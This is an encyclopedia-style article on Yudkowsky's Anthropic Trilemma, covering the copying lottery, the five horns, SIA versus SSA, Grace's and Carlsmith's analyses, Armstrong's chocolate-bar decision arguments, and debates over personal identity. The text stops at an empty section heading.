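# Yudkowsky's Anthropic Trilemma and the debate over subjective anticipation

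## The copying lottery and Yudkowsky's five horns

The Anthropic Trilemma is a puzzle about what people should expect to experience next if someone could copy their minds and then merge the copies. "Anthropic" here means reasoning from the fact of one's own existence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posed the puzzle in September 2009 in a post of the same name on the forum LessWrong. He listed five possible answers, which he called horns, and found a difficulty in each.

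Copying a person seems to split their future. If someone stops a conscious computer program, duplicates it and starts both instances, one earlier person has two successors. If one successor will see red and the other green, it seems that the earlier person should expect each colour with probability 1/2. This expectation about what one will experience next is called subjective anticipation. It differs from self-locating probability, which is the probability that one is a particular copy or is in a particular place or time. The philosopher Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) describes self-locating uncertainty as uncertainty about one's "own spatial or temporal location in the world". A copy who has just woken, with her eyes still shut, can wonder which successor she is. Before the copying, the person knows who she is and what both successors will see,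 but she still seems able to wonder which colour she will see.

The puzzle also draws on quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Each branch has a complex number called its amplitude, and under the Born rule, the probability of seeing an outcome is the square of the amplitude's magnitude. Participants in this debate call this square the branch's measure, and they also use the word for the weight, or "amount of experience", of a copy on a computer. When someone tosses a fair quantum coin, half of that person's measure goes into each branch. Why expectation should follow measure is an open problem, and Yudkowsky wrote only that it does so "for unknown reasons".

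By 2009 these writers had known the question of copying for twelve years. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised it in September 1997 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, and Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both replied.

### Dai's coin toss

Dai (1997), in *copying related probability question*, imagined a volunteer who takes a sleeping pill. If a fair coin then lands heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of the volunteer and wakes the two in identical rooms, where neither can tell which one he is. If it lands tails, the volunteer wakes alone. The experimenter asks everyone who wakes how probable it is that he is a clone and that the coin landed heads. He then tells the original that he is not a clone and asks him about the coin again. Dai thought two sets of answers were defensible, which in order are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3, or 1/3, 2/3 and 1/2.

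Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: copying related probability question*, chose the first set. He argued that waking up gives the volunteer no new information about the coin, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. That half splits equally between being the original and being the clone, at 1/4 each. When the original learns that he is not the clone, he rules out the clone's 1/4, which leaves 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The probability of heads therefore falls to 1/3.

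Dai preferred the second set, and his follow-up (1997) in the same thread began from the last question. Suppose a sleeper knows that he is the original, and learns that heads would have led the experimenter to make a duplicate, store a brain scan, or boil a glass of water. Dai thought heads has probability 1/2 in all of these cases, because the toss could only have rearranged some matter out of sight. The original in the experiment has the same information once he learns that he is not the clone, so he should also answer 1/2. This makes "heads, and I am the original" as probable as "tails, and I am the original". Given heads, he is as likely to be the clone as the original, so "heads, and I am the clone" has the same probability too. Each of the three cases therefore has probability 1/3, and two of them involve heads, so the probability of heads is 2/3 before he learns whether he is the clone.

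The result looks odd, as Dai admitted, because the volunteer says 1/2 before falling asleep and 2/3 on waking. But the rival answers are odd in the same way. If a flaw in the process lets originals recognise themselves, on Yudkowsky's reckoning the volunteer says 1/2 before falling asleep and 1/3 on waking.

Bostrom (1997), in the same thread, connected the problem with the Doomsday argument, which draws conclusions about humanity's future from one's own place in the sequence of all humans. He borrowed a case from the philosopher John Leslie in which God, in an empty universe, creates ten humans if a coin lands heads and one if it lands tails. The Self-Indication Assumption favours heads, because it treats one's existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in one's situation exist. Bostrom called the assumption "very dubious (and probably false)". But he thought the case changed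 if many other people exist whichever way the coin lands. With a thousand such people, those created by the toss make up about 1% of humanity after heads and 0.1% after tails, so a person who learns that the toss produced him has ordinary evidence for heads, by a factor of about ten.

### A trillion winners for ten seconds

Yudkowsky's lottery turns this kind of counting into a way to get what one wants. He supposed that three running copies of a program contain three times as much experience as one. He also needed a way to undo the copying without singling out one copy as the survivor. His merge compares two programs bit by bit, keeps the bits if they match, and deletes the whole program if they differ anywhere. The merged program depends equally on both, since changing any bit of either would destroy the result.

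The player is a computer program. She buys a ticket in a lottery with odds of a billion to one. A quantum process picks the winner, so every ticket wins in some branch. Just before the draw, she leaves instructions with the computer and suspends herself. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes her. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her and runs them for ten seconds, long enough for each to read "You won!" on a screen. It then suspends the copies, merges them and starts the single program that results.

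Before the copying, the winning branch has a weight of 10⁻⁹ and the losing branches together have a weight of almost exactly 1. Making a trillion copies multiplies the winning weight by 10¹², to 1,000. Five seconds after waking, winning experience outweighs losing experience by 1,000 to 1 and makes up 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, of the total.

| Moment | Weight of winning | Weight of losing | Share of winning |
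|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | 10⁻⁹ | about 1 | one in a billion |
| Five seconds after waking | 1,000 | about 1 | about 99.9% |
| Fifteen seconds after waking | 10⁻⁹ | about 1 | one in a billion |

So it seems the player can close her eyes and be fairly sure of seeing a win when she opens them, even though everyone else sees her lose at the usual rate. The merge should not affect her experience, because a program cannot detect how many processors it runs on.

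One reader of the post objected that each winner gets only a trillionth of the prize. Another answered that the player could wish for something that does not divide, such as a friend's win or a lucky guess at someone's encryption key, which every copy would enjoy in full. A third restated the case without quantum mechanics, using a computer that runs a virtual world with a billion inhabitants, then makes a billion copies of that world with a different winner in each. This reader suspected that the advantage would vanish if all the inhabitants could use the copying trick. It would not, because each world would hold a trillion copies of its winner for ten seconds beside about a billion losers, so 99.9% of those awake would have won.

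Yudkowsky's 1997 answer would have blocked the trick at the start. If copies share the probability of the branch that produced them, each of the trillion winners has a probability of 10⁻²¹, and together they have one in a billion. The drawback is the shift that Dai had pointed out, in which someone who learns that he is the original must lower his probability that any copying took place.

### Winning after five seconds, losing after fifteen

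Someone who takes the first horn accepts the arithmetic and its consequence, which is that people would have what Yudkowsky called "anthropic psychic powers." By using some computing power for a few seconds, they could steer their own futures into chosen branches of reality, and nobody else could detect it. Yudkowsky found no contradiction in this but was reluctant to believe it.

The second horn came from Bostrom, to whom Yudkowsky had put the problem. On Bostrom's answer the player should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Each half is reasonable by itself, since it follows the weights at that moment. The trouble is in joining them. Write W₅ and L₅ for experiencing a win or a loss at five seconds, and W₁₅ for experiencing a win at fifteen. The law of total probability requires that

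P(W₁₅) = P(W₁₅ | W₅) × P(W₅) + P(W₁₅ | L₅) × P(L₅).

A player who has seen the winning screen will still remember it ten seconds later, so the first conditional probability is about 1. A player who has lost stays a loser, so the second is about 0. With P(W₅) at 0.999, the right-hand side comes to 0.999. Bostrom's answer makes the left-hand side one in a billion. Accepting it means giving up the rule that probabilities over a sequence of experiences are built from the conditional probabilities of its steps, which Yudkowsky was also unwilling to do.

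A milder version of the same conflict had appeared ten years earlier. In *Re: predictions*, Christopher Maloney (1999) discussed a woman who sees the result of a coin toss and is copied only if it was heads. If a hundred people do this, about fifty see heads and are copied. There are then 150 people, of whom 100 remember heads, so the chance of heads seems to have risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Yet nobody's memory has changed, and a person who saw heads is certain to go on remembering it. In another message titled *Re: predictions* (1999), a correspondent who signed as Hal argued that this certainty has no sound basis, because it comes from ordinary life, where nobody has met a copying machine. Maloney could not reconcile this reply with his sense of a stream of consciousness.

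Bostrom (1998), also in *Re: predictions*, had already illustrated his method with an experimenter who tosses two coins, sees only the first, and is duplicated if both landed heads. Assuming that all the possible outcomes exist, three people remember the first coin landing heads, and two of them will find that the second did too. Each should therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to the second coin having landed heads. Counting successors in this way at five seconds and again at fifteen gives the answer to the lottery.

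Several readers in 2009 tried to save the law of total probability by changing one of its terms. They said that merging kills people, so a winner at five seconds has only one chance in a trillion of being the person who goes on. The arithmetic then works. The 1,000 units of winning weight shrink to 10⁻⁹, the losers keep their 1, and winners are again one in a billion among those who still exist at fifteen seconds. But the player must then close her eyes 99.9% sure that she will be dead within fifteen seconds. It is also hard to say which winners die because, as one commenter observed, the merge treats them all alike, and each has an unbroken causal path to the person who spends the money.

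A more damaging suggestion, from one reader, was to leave out the merge. The winner could spend the prize on computing equipment and keep the extra copies running in lockstep permanently. The winning weight then stays at 1,000, and Bostrom's method gives 99.9% at both five and fifteen seconds. The law of total probability holds throughout, but the player now keeps the psychic powers, so the second horn avoids the first only for players who agree to merge.

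The third horn is to deny that anyone has a personal future. On this view, there will be an Eliezer Yudkowsky and a Britney Spears in five seconds, and no further fact makes one of them the continuation of the present Yudkowsky. He could not accept this because he could not let go of the question "What will I see happen next?"

### Copies that weigh nothing

The fourth horn denies that a trillion identical copies contain more experience than one. If identical copies count only once, the winning branch keeps its weight of 10⁻⁹ and the player gains nothing. Yudkowsky thought this led to the problem of Boltzmann brains, which are minds with false memories that form by chance fluctuation in a very large universe.

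In a large enough universe, every possible brain state turns up somewhere by accident. A brain exactly like yours has formed out of chaos, and so have brains with every kind of garbled experience. Someone who counts copies can reply that ordinary brains in your state, with true memories, far outnumber the accidental ones, provided that cosmology supports this. Someone who ignores copies can't say this, because they give an experience shared by a trillion evolved creatures no more weight than one produced by a single fluctuation. The orderliness of your memories is then no longer a reason to trust them.

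Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, had worked out a version of this argument. He called the view that two identical brains have two experiences Duplication, and the view that they have one Unification. Suppose that the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. In a universe that contains every possible observation, some deluded or unlucky observers still read 3.1 kelvin. Under Duplication, nearly all observers read 2.7, so your reading of 2.7 is evidence for the true value. Under Unification, there is exactly one of each precise experience, and readings of 3.1 are just as frequent as readings of 2.7. Bostrom added that having more distinguishable ways of seeing "2.7" would not help, because their number would be the same whatever the real temperature was. Unification also has the troubling moral implication that torturing a person in an infinite universe would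 add no pain, because every possible pain already exists somewhere.

This is a good argument against ignoring copies altogether, but it is less clear that it requires counting the copies inside the player's computer. In a comment on the post, Silas Barta suggested treating copies that know they share a memory as one experience, while counting a brain that arose independently in a distant galaxy separately. Under that rule, real people could still outweigh Boltzmann brains, and the lottery trick would fail.

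But Yudkowsky had a second objection, which also applies to Barta's rule. If each of the trillion winners sees a small detail that differs from copy to copy, they have a trillion different experiences, and even someone who ignores duplicates has to count them all. If each winner then forgets the detail, the programs become identical again and can merge as before. The winning weight was 1,000 for a few seconds, so the trick works again. Yudkowsky therefore doubted that the fourth horn changed anything, and he kept the name "trilemma" even though his list had five horns.

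### What quantum branches conserve

According to *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, ignoring copies is also in tension with many-worlds physics. Someone may hold that the number of physical copies of an experience cannot matter because it is not well defined. But they must still let the measure of a branch matter, or the Born probabilities lose their meaning.

Yudkowsky's fifth horn relies on the fact that splitting a quantum branch leaves its total measure unchanged, even though the number of copies grows. If a branch divides evenly into N parts, each part has the original amplitude divided by √N. Squaring that gives each part 1/N of the original measure, so the total stays the same. Suppose the player splits by quantum branching inside a large coherent superposition, such as a quantum computer might sustain. If she wins, her measure of 10⁻⁹ divides into a trillion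 parts of 10⁻²¹, which add up to 10⁻⁹ again when they recombine. She should therefore expect a win with probability one in a billion at both five and fifteen seconds. She gains no psychic powers, and the law of total probability holds at every step.

Yudkowsky thought it remarkable that the only kind of splitting people have experienced behaves exactly the way that avoids the trilemma. He could not see how to write matching rules for computers, where the number of processors running a mind can rise or fall and an operator can move processors from one set of minds to another.

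The amount of hardware is one candidate for a conserved quantity. *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* includes an argument, with some reservations about what "experience" means, that if two thin computers hold twice the experience of one, joining them into a single thick computer should lose none of it. Merging would then conserve weight, but copying would still add weight whenever someone switched on new machines. A player who kept all the hardware would keep a weight of 1,000 after the merge, so conserving weight only at the merge leads back to the first horn.

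Bostrom's analysis doesn't help here either. He imagined splitting a computer's copper wires lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary plane down the middle of a wire changes nothing, and neither does moving apart two halves that are already insulated from each other, so the second stream of experience must begin when someone slides the insulation in and the halves stop depending on each other. He also argued that with unreliable components, the number of experiences can be a fraction. This explains when one mind becomes two, but the total amount of experience still goes up, whereas a quantum split would leave half the weight on each side.

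Dai replied under the post that early in those twelve years he had spent quite some time trying to make probabilities of future experience work for agents who copy and merge. He eventually gave up and turned to updateless decision theory, which does not use such probabilities. Much later, in an essay mostly about surviving in unlikely quantum branches, James Miller and Alexey Turchin argued that the trilemma is a dilemma. One must either accept that people can manipulate the probabilities of what they will observe, or give up the ordinary view of how probabilities combine or of the continuity of the person.

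## Smaller lotteries and rules for dividing anticipation among copies

Two rules are prominent in arguments about what a copy should believe when she wakes. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), she multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of people in her situation if that hypothesis is true. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she reasons as if drawn at random from the actual observers in some chosen class, called the reference class, so she multiplies by the fraction of that class who are in her situation. If hypothesis H puts N(H) people in her situation and R(H) people in the class, the rules are

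SIA: P(H | my situation) ∝ P(H) × N(H)

SSA: P(H | my situation) ∝ P(H) × N(H) / R(H).

SIA and SSA give different probabilities for heads in Dai's 1997 coin toss, in which two people wake after heads and one after tails. SIA gives 2/3, which was Dai's answer, because twice as many people wake after heads. If the reference class contains only those who wake in the experiment, SSA gives 1/2, which was Yudkowsky's answer. Everyone in that class is in the same situation whichever way the coin lands, so waking doesn't change the probability.

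Both rules apply to someone who has already woken. Yudkowsky's lottery asks what the player should expect before the copying.

### Four winners and one loser

Katja Grace, a researcher who specialised in anthropic reasoning, argued in 2011 that the trilemma conflates these two questions. She left out the merge, which she thought was not causing the problem, and made the numbers smaller. In her version, a player enters a lottery with even odds and wakes for ten seconds as one person, having either won or lost. The player then goes back to sleep. If she won, four copies of her wake up, and if she lost, she wakes alone.

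If we count copies, winning has a weight of 4 × 1/2 and losing has a weight of 1 × 1/2, so the player should expect to be a winner at the second waking with probability 80%. The law of total probability gives 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2, or 50%. So anyone who thinks extra copies make a future more likely faces the difficulty in Bostrom's answer even without a merge. The two methods differ only in how they handle copying. Under the law of total probability, copying is like another coin toss and divides the player's expectation among the copies, while counting gives each copy the full weight of the person she came from.

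Grace thought the right answer depended on what the player means by her future. Suppose her future is a single thread that takes one branch at every fork. The thread reaches the loser with probability 1/2 and each of the four winners with probability 1/8, so the player should expect to win with probability 1/2. Making more copies cannot raise this, because at most one of them is her. Grace compared it to knowing that you will remain the person in red underpants while someone makes many copies of you in green ones. The number of people in green underpants in a possible world gives you no reason to expect to end up in that world.

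The copies, however, cannot tell whether the thread runs through them. Under SIA, someone at the second waking has a 20% chance of being the winner on the thread, a 60% chance of being one of the other winners and a 20% chance of being the loser, so she should be 80% sure that she has won. If she learned that she was the player's real future, she would go back to 50%.

If instead all the copies are equally the player's future, she should expect a 50% chance of becoming four people. It makes no sense to give her an 80% chance of becoming one of them, since nothing would make her one winner rather than another. A copy who wakes up should still be 80% sure of having won.

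The player might only be asking what share of her future selves will be winners. That share is 50% at the first waking and 80% at the second, which seems to violate the law of total probability, but Grace showed that people were misapplying the law. For a person picked from the second waking, it should use the 80% probability that she is descended from a winner, not the 50% probability of being a winner at the first waking. The same correction resolves the apparent incoherence in Bostrom's answer. In Yudkowsky's lottery, 99.9% of the experience at five seconds is of winning, but after the merge only one person in a billion has a win in her past.

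Grace's main conclusion was that the player's expectation beforehand need not match what a copy should believe later. You are more likely to come from a large family than a small one, but that doesn't mean you will have many children. This also weakens Yudkowsky's reason for counting copies, which was to avoid concluding that we are Boltzmann brains. Avoiding that conclusion only requires people who already exist to favour worlds with more people like them, not to expect their own futures to lie in such worlds.

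This separates Yudkowsky's questions well but doesn't fully answer the one he cared about. Grace left open which of the three meanings is correct, and the first requires a fact about the thread that no copy could detect. One commenter could not imagine how a world in which you become only copy A would differ from one in which you become only copy B, since both copies exist and have the same experiences in either case.

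The thread also needs a rule for repeated copying. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma* discusses a calculation for someone copied 99 times in a row. If she has a 50% chance of still being the original after each copying, her chance at the end is 0.5⁹⁹, or practically zero. The essay rejects this multiplication and puts her chance of being a copy after the 99th copying at 50%. If the machine copies only the original each time, a hundred people exist at the end, and simple counting gives each a 1% chance of being the original. Grace's rule, which divides anticipation equally at each fork, gives 0.5⁹⁹. Her rule keeps the lottery's odds unchanged, but each winner's share depends on the order in which the machine makes the winners.

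If the merge is restored to the thought experiment, a player who follows SIA and keeps her eyes shut should still change her belief without seeing anything new. She should be almost sure at five seconds that she has won and almost sure at fifteen seconds that she has lost.

### Moving a boulder by thought

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted this swing and argued in 2021 that SSA has worse consequences. In his example, you are alone in the world with a puppy, and a boulder is about to crush it. You can't reach the puppy, but you have a button that creates a trillion people. You firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves.

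Suppose one in a billion boulders like this one swerves. If the boulder swerves, you are the only person in the reference class. If it doesn't, you are one of about a trillion. SSA therefore gives odds of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², or 1,000 to 1, that the boulder will swerve. The player in Yudkowsky's lottery gets the same odds by copying herself, but here they come from a threat to create strangers. A follower of SSA would believe beforehand that the threat would work, and would pay for such a button.

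To get a similar effect under SIA, you would need a machine that makes a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if the boulder swerves. Before going into a room, you should still expect the puppy to die, but once inside, you should be confident that it lived. If someone then merges the copies, or kills all but one, the person who comes out should again expect the puppy to be dead. Carlsmith thought the same answer was right for the trilemma.

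But if everyone leaves their room without merging, the person who went in can predict that he will soon be very confident of something false. Carlsmith compared him to the number 672, drawn from a bucket of a thousand numbers. If the number could think, it would reasonably but wrongly take its own selection as evidence of many draws. A note saying that the puppy is dead would almost always correct the original person, but in the rare case where the boulder swerves, it would mislead a trillion copies. Whether he should leave himself the note depends on whose beliefs he wants to be accurate, which is close to the question that Grace left open.

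SIA also has a problem case, which Bostrom called the Presumptuous Philosopher. If one cosmological theory implies a trillion times as many observers in our situation as another, a follower of SIA must think it a trillion times as likely before anyone runs an experiment. Carlsmith replied that SSA is just as presumptuous about theories that differ in how many observers are in situations other than ours. He also objected that nobody can say what belongs in a reference class, or why it should include observers but not rocks and electrons. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock 2025) argues more generally that this kind of inference works for any set of things subject to uncertain selection and has no special connection with observers. If so, treating the number of minds in a computer as evidence requires a separate argument.

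### Trading in chocolate bars

A commenter on Grace's post wanted to settle these questions by looking at decisions, and wrote that beliefs "should pay rent in decision making." Grace saw no reason to trust her intuitions about decisions more than those about probability. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong had already tried the commenter's approach in three posts in February 2011, using trades in chocolate bars instead of feelings of anticipation.

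The player in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery and becomes a trillion copies if she wins. She follows SIA and values every bar equally. She thinks a hundred copies enjoying the same experience are no better than one, so before the copying she cares about the average pleasure of her future copies. Each copy cares only about herself, except that when all the copies are about to merge, she cares about the merged person as much as herself.

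Before the draw, the player refuses to give up a bar in return for two bars if she wins, whether they go to one copy, to every copy or to the merged person. In this sense she does not expect to win. After the draw, someone makes an offer to everyone who is awake, before they know the result. Each may give up a bar now and receive two if she has won. A one-in-a-million chance multiplied by a trillion copies gives odds of a million to one on having won. Each copy's expected profit is therefore

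2 × 10⁶/(10⁶ + 1) − 1 ≈ 1 bar,

and she accepts. Armstrong's post gives the gain as 1999/1001, or about two bars, which doesn't fit his set-up. It would be right for Yudkowsky's billion-to-one ticket if a winner also kept the bar she had staked. The mistake doesn't matter, since the copy accepts in either case.

But the player before the draw would hate this trade, because by her reckoning she would almost certainly lose a bar and have only a one-in-a-million chance of gaining one. She would give up nearly a whole bar to stop her copies from getting the offer. This is a preference reversal, and a trader who knew about it could take her money. Armstrong concluded that his intuitions were wrong.

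One commenter thought the reversal was harmless and compared it to a breakdown that you know is coming. During the breakdown, you will forget the warning and wrongly believe that you are dying, so you would refuse to give up one bar now for five bars later. It makes sense to give someone two bars to arrange the trade for you, which leaves you three bars ahead. The commenter thought that copying also only removes knowledge, so the losses are limited. The comparison is imperfect because the breakdown gives you a false belief, while Armstrong's copies reason correctly by the rule that the player accepted from the start.

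*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma II* begins again from four assumptions. First, the player does not intrinsically value having a particular number of copies. Second, her preferences never reverse, so she would never pay to change a copy's decision and no copy would pay to change hers. Third, all her copies make the same decisions about purely personal goods as she would. Fourth, no copy has a special status.

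Armstrong argued that copies who satisfy these assumptions must all share one set of values. If a copy cared more about her own chocolate than about another's, she would accept a tiny gain for herself at the other's expense, and the original player would want to prevent it. He then argued that personal pleasures must add up across copies. Suppose that ten extra copies will exist for a short time, and you can have one bar now or two bars while they exist. The existence of copies who get no chocolate shouldn't make you less patient, but averaging would have that effect. Averaged over all eleven people, your two bars would be worth only 2/11, or 0.18, so you should take the single bar now. If you add instead, your two bars keep their full value. Concerns about the world in general, such as wanting everyone to have a good meal, do not grow with the number of copies.

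*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma III* applies the new rule to the lottery. The table compares how many bars the player expects to get back for each bar she gives up.

| Offer | Return if copies' pleasures average | Return if they add |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw: two bars to one copy if she wins | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Before the draw: two bars to every copy if she wins | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 million |
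| Before the draw: two bars to the merged person if she wins | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| After the copying: two bars to herself if she has won | about 2 | about 2 |

The reversal disappears because the player now approves of her copies' trade, which is worth about a million bars to her in advance. She also follows Bostrom's pattern, paying for chocolate that the winners eat during the ten seconds but not for chocolate that the merged person eats afterwards. Her choices involve no contradiction because the value of a win rises and falls.

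Armstrong gave three interpretations of these choices. In the first, a player who uses SIA starts out expecting to lose and changes her mind after the draw. In the second, a player who uses SSA never expects to have won, but she values chocolate more when she has many copies, a view Armstrong found ugly. He preferred the third, in which the player keeps the objective odds of the lottery throughout and treats her decision as made for every copy at once, so that more chocolate is at stake if she has won. No experiment could distinguish the three interpretations. The third resembles the anthropic decision theory that Armstrong later developed.

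Armstrong's method makes brief copies very valuable. A commenter calculated that someone who adds pleasures should give up 18 chocolate bars to create ten copies who each eat some chocolate and then vanish. The commenter would rather have two bars than one bar and a million short-lived copies with a bar each. In another example on LessWrong, a cinema charges an AI 10 units for a film worth 100, or 1,000 units to clone the AI ten thousand times, show all the clones the film and merge them. Adding makes the second offer worth almost a million units, but the writer thought a sane AI would decline it. Armstrong agreed that his result was counterintuitive and said that if it was unacceptable, one of the assumptions had to be wrong. His method shows how to avoid losing money to a trader, but it cannot establish that a trillion identical pleasures are worth having.

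### Merging as death, and paths chosen backwards

Armstrong's player treats the merged person as herself. The commenters on *The Anthropic Trilemma* who thought that merging kills people defended the idea with cases in which the people are not identical. One imagined joining half of one person's brain to half of another's and throwing away the rest. Two people would become one, so someone would have died. On this argument, identical copies seem different only because nobody can tell which one is missing, but any of them could have gone on to live a separate life. Another commenter suggested giving each winner a serial number. The survivor is certain to remember winning, but the chance that she will remember any particular winner's number is only one in a trillion.

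The opposing argument began with a computer whose wires are thicker than necessary. An engineer could peel away half the material without harming the person running on it. That half could have supported a second person, but it didn't while both halves processed the same inputs together. On this view a person is a pattern, and merging identical copies only removes redundant material. The serial numbers don't settle the matter, because they make the copies different before the merge. The rule about death therefore depends on whether identical copies are separate people.

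Another proposal in the thread was to choose a person's path by starting at its end. You list every death of someone you regard as a copy of yourself, pick one at random according to quantum measure, and then pick at random among the paths that lead to it. In Yudkowsky's lottery, the merged winner dies once, in a branch with a measure of 10⁻⁹, while the losers have a measure of almost 1. Under this rule, the player should expect a win with probability one in a billion at both five and fifteen seconds. The law of total probability holds because she follows one complete path.

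If the trillion winners never merge, there are a trillion deaths in the winning branch, and the player should be 99.9% sure of winning. The proposer accepted this and said that n copies give log(n) bits of influence over one's path. A trillion copies give about 40 bits, and winning a billion-to-one lottery takes about 30. Killing the copies doesn't help, because the player should then expect to win and die seconds later. The rule also makes what she should expect to see today depend on copying that may happen decades from now. If she will make a trillion lasting copies in old age only if she won the lottery in her youth, then under the rule she should expect to win before the draw takes place. The proposer acknowledged that the rule lets people send information back in time.

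### Does twice the hardware hold twice the person?

All these rules require a definition of what counts as one copy. Yudkowsky continued to look for an answer that did not imply he was a Boltzmann brain. One commenter took an essay he wrote in December 2012 to mean that he would reject any theory with that implication, even one that reduced anthropic reasoning to physics and logic. The commenter didn't see the implication as a problem for the theory, because a Boltzmann brain can't change its situation and gains nothing by anticipating it. Another reader answered that a belief can be correct even if it makes no difference to what anyone does.

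In November 2013, someone asked whether Yudkowsky's views on the trilemma had changed. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky himself, replied that he was moving towards the idea that a computer made of twice as much material has "twice as much person inside", though he wasn't yet convinced. If someone slowly splits a flat computer in half, there is no exact moment at which the halves become separate causal processes. If the weight given to each copy depended on its amount of material, that weight would not have to jump at any moment during the split, and it would behave somewhat like the measure of quantum branches.

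A reader objected that the program couldn't detect this extra weight, because its data are the same on any amount of hardware. Someone else replied that the program can't detect whether it is running at all, so by that reasoning one copy should count no more than no copies. Yudkowsky, when asked, said he didn't know whether a mind would also have more weight if it ran on the rods of a mechanical computer than if it were spread across computer memory.

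The AI researcher Paul Christiano had given another argument that people running on thicker computers have more weight, using an approach that Dai originated in the late 1990s and has since rejected. It gives an observer more weight if a shorter computer program can pick out her experiences. If a computer is two atoms thick, one program can pick out the upper layer and another program of the same length can pick out the lower layer, so a person running on it has twice the weight of someone running on a single layer. Splitting the layers apart doesn't change the number of programs.

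Carlsmith examined the approach in 2021 and doubted that thickness should count. The approach seems to imply that a simulated person should pay a lot to move to thicker wires, even though she could never notice the difference. The main argument against ignoring thickness is that it leaves the moment of splitting vague, but philosophers already accept vagueness about many things that matter. Carlsmith also saw no reason why the shortest program would search through atoms. It might search through whole computers or causal structures, and then thickness would not count.

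He illustrated the problem with such weights using two wakings of the same person, in rooms numbered 1 and 2. Under one simple version of the rule, room 1 is three times as likely as room 2 because the number 2 takes an extra binary digit to write. By these weights, a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 has an expected value of $5. But if the person accepts it in both rooms, the combined result is always a $40 loss.

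## Whether there is a personal future to anticipate

All these rules for dividing anticipation assume that a person has future experiences to anticipate. The third horn of Yudkowsky's trilemma is to reject this assumption. If no continuing subjective experience connects Yudkowsky today to Yudkowsky tomorrow, he cannot meaningfully expect to wake up as himself rather than as Britney Spears.

Yudkowsky worried that selfishness makes no sense if there is no personal future to anticipate. A selfish person cares more about his own future experiences than about other people's. If no future experiences are his own, he should fear his neighbour's pain tomorrow as much as pain in the body he now calls his. Yudkowsky doubted that a truly selfish person could calmly jump off a cliff because someone else would hit the ground. He granted that evolution might have given him this intuition. But explaining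 it away felt to him like a "fake reduction", because he would still be just as confused about which physical processes have experiences.

### Selfishness without a thread

Many commenters on *The Anthropic Trilemma* accepted the third horn but denied that it had this consequence. One argued that a person is a particular bundle of memories, character traits and habits of thought, and that selfishness means caring about whoever has that bundle. In five seconds, Yudkowsky will still have nearly all of his bundle and Britney Spears will have almost none of it, so on this view he has a selfish reason to stay away from cliffs.

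A reply in a later discussion, *dissolving the thread of personal identity*, takes a similar approach to the question of waking up as Britney Spears. If this means that someone with your memories wakes up in her body, it is very unlikely. If it means that someone with her memories wakes up in her body and is mysteriously you, the writer doubted that the idea was coherent. On this view, personal identity is "somewhat conventional but not arbitrary".

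Resemblance alone doesn't account for the way people care about themselves, though. Suppose a machine duplicates you, and both copies learn that one of them is about to go over a cliff. The copies are identical, but each would much prefer the other to fall. One commenter took this to show that concern for your own future differs from concern for beings very like you. The defender of resemblance replied that the instinct is wrong. The commenter conceded only that it is badly adapted to a world with copying machines.

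Another reader noticed that the bundle view leaves out probability. Even if identity isn't fundamental, people have to plan, which requires knowing how likely they are to see one thing rather than another in five seconds. The reply was that such probabilities work well in ordinary life but break down once people can be copied and merged.

### A hundred quantum coins

In a single reply to several commenters, Yudkowsky argued that if his concern determines which successors are his, he should be able to win the lottery by changing what he cares about. But even if he firmly resolved to care only about versions of himself who win, and reserved the name "Eliezer Yudkowsky" for them, he would still wake up the next day, look at the losing numbers and wonder what had gone wrong.

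Yudkowsky gave a second version with a quantum coin. Someone who resolves to care only about the successors who see heads is trying to send all of his measure into that branch, but only half goes there. After a hundred tosses, the branch with nothing but heads has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original measure, less than one part in 10³⁰. In all the other branches, someone with his memories has seen tails at least once. Yudkowsky concluded that anticipation seems to operate at a more primitive level than a person's values. He agreed that a question nobody can answer must be a wrong question, but did not think this meant there was no question.

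One commenter objected that, by his own stipulation, the people who see tails are not him, so their disappointment proves nothing. The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, was that a man who jumps off a cliff and decides not to care about hitting the ground will still hit it.

Both sides expect nearly all the successors to see tails, so the tosses cannot show whether a thread exists. The tosses do count against the idea that people can choose their successors. Another commenter also rejected that idea but still accepted the third horn. On this commenter's account, you care especially about one of the organisms that will exist in five minutes, the one with a certain causal connection to you. Natural selection probably settled which kind of connection that is, the commenter argued, so making resolutions about it has no effect. The commenter asked doubters how their experience would differ if this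 account were true.

This explains the fear of cliffs well. It gives less guidance about copying, which our ancestors never encountered. A commenter also asked what evolution would have led the Ebborians to expect. These are Yudkowsky's imaginary creatures, whose flat brains can split into two thinner ones. Suppose an event X happens in half of all quantum branches and doubles an Ebborian's resources, and the Ebborian splits in two whenever X happens. Averaged over the branches, two descendants remember X happening for every one who remembers it not happening. Since selection favours whatever produces more descendants, the commenter argued that Ebborians would evolve to expect X with probability 2/3.

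Another reader saw that a bookmaker could take money from Ebborians with this expectation. An Ebborian who gives X a probability of 2/3 would risk two coins to win one if X happens. The bookmaker collects two coins in half the branches and pays one in the other half, for an average profit of half a coin. He makes no profit if he must pay a coin to each of the two successors. Whether 2/3 is a sensible expectation therefore depends on how the Ebborian values what its successors receive. A human's sense of anticipation may likewise reflect how humans reproduce. If so, it is poor evidence about the right way to count copies.

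### Fifty years of torture or a speck of dust

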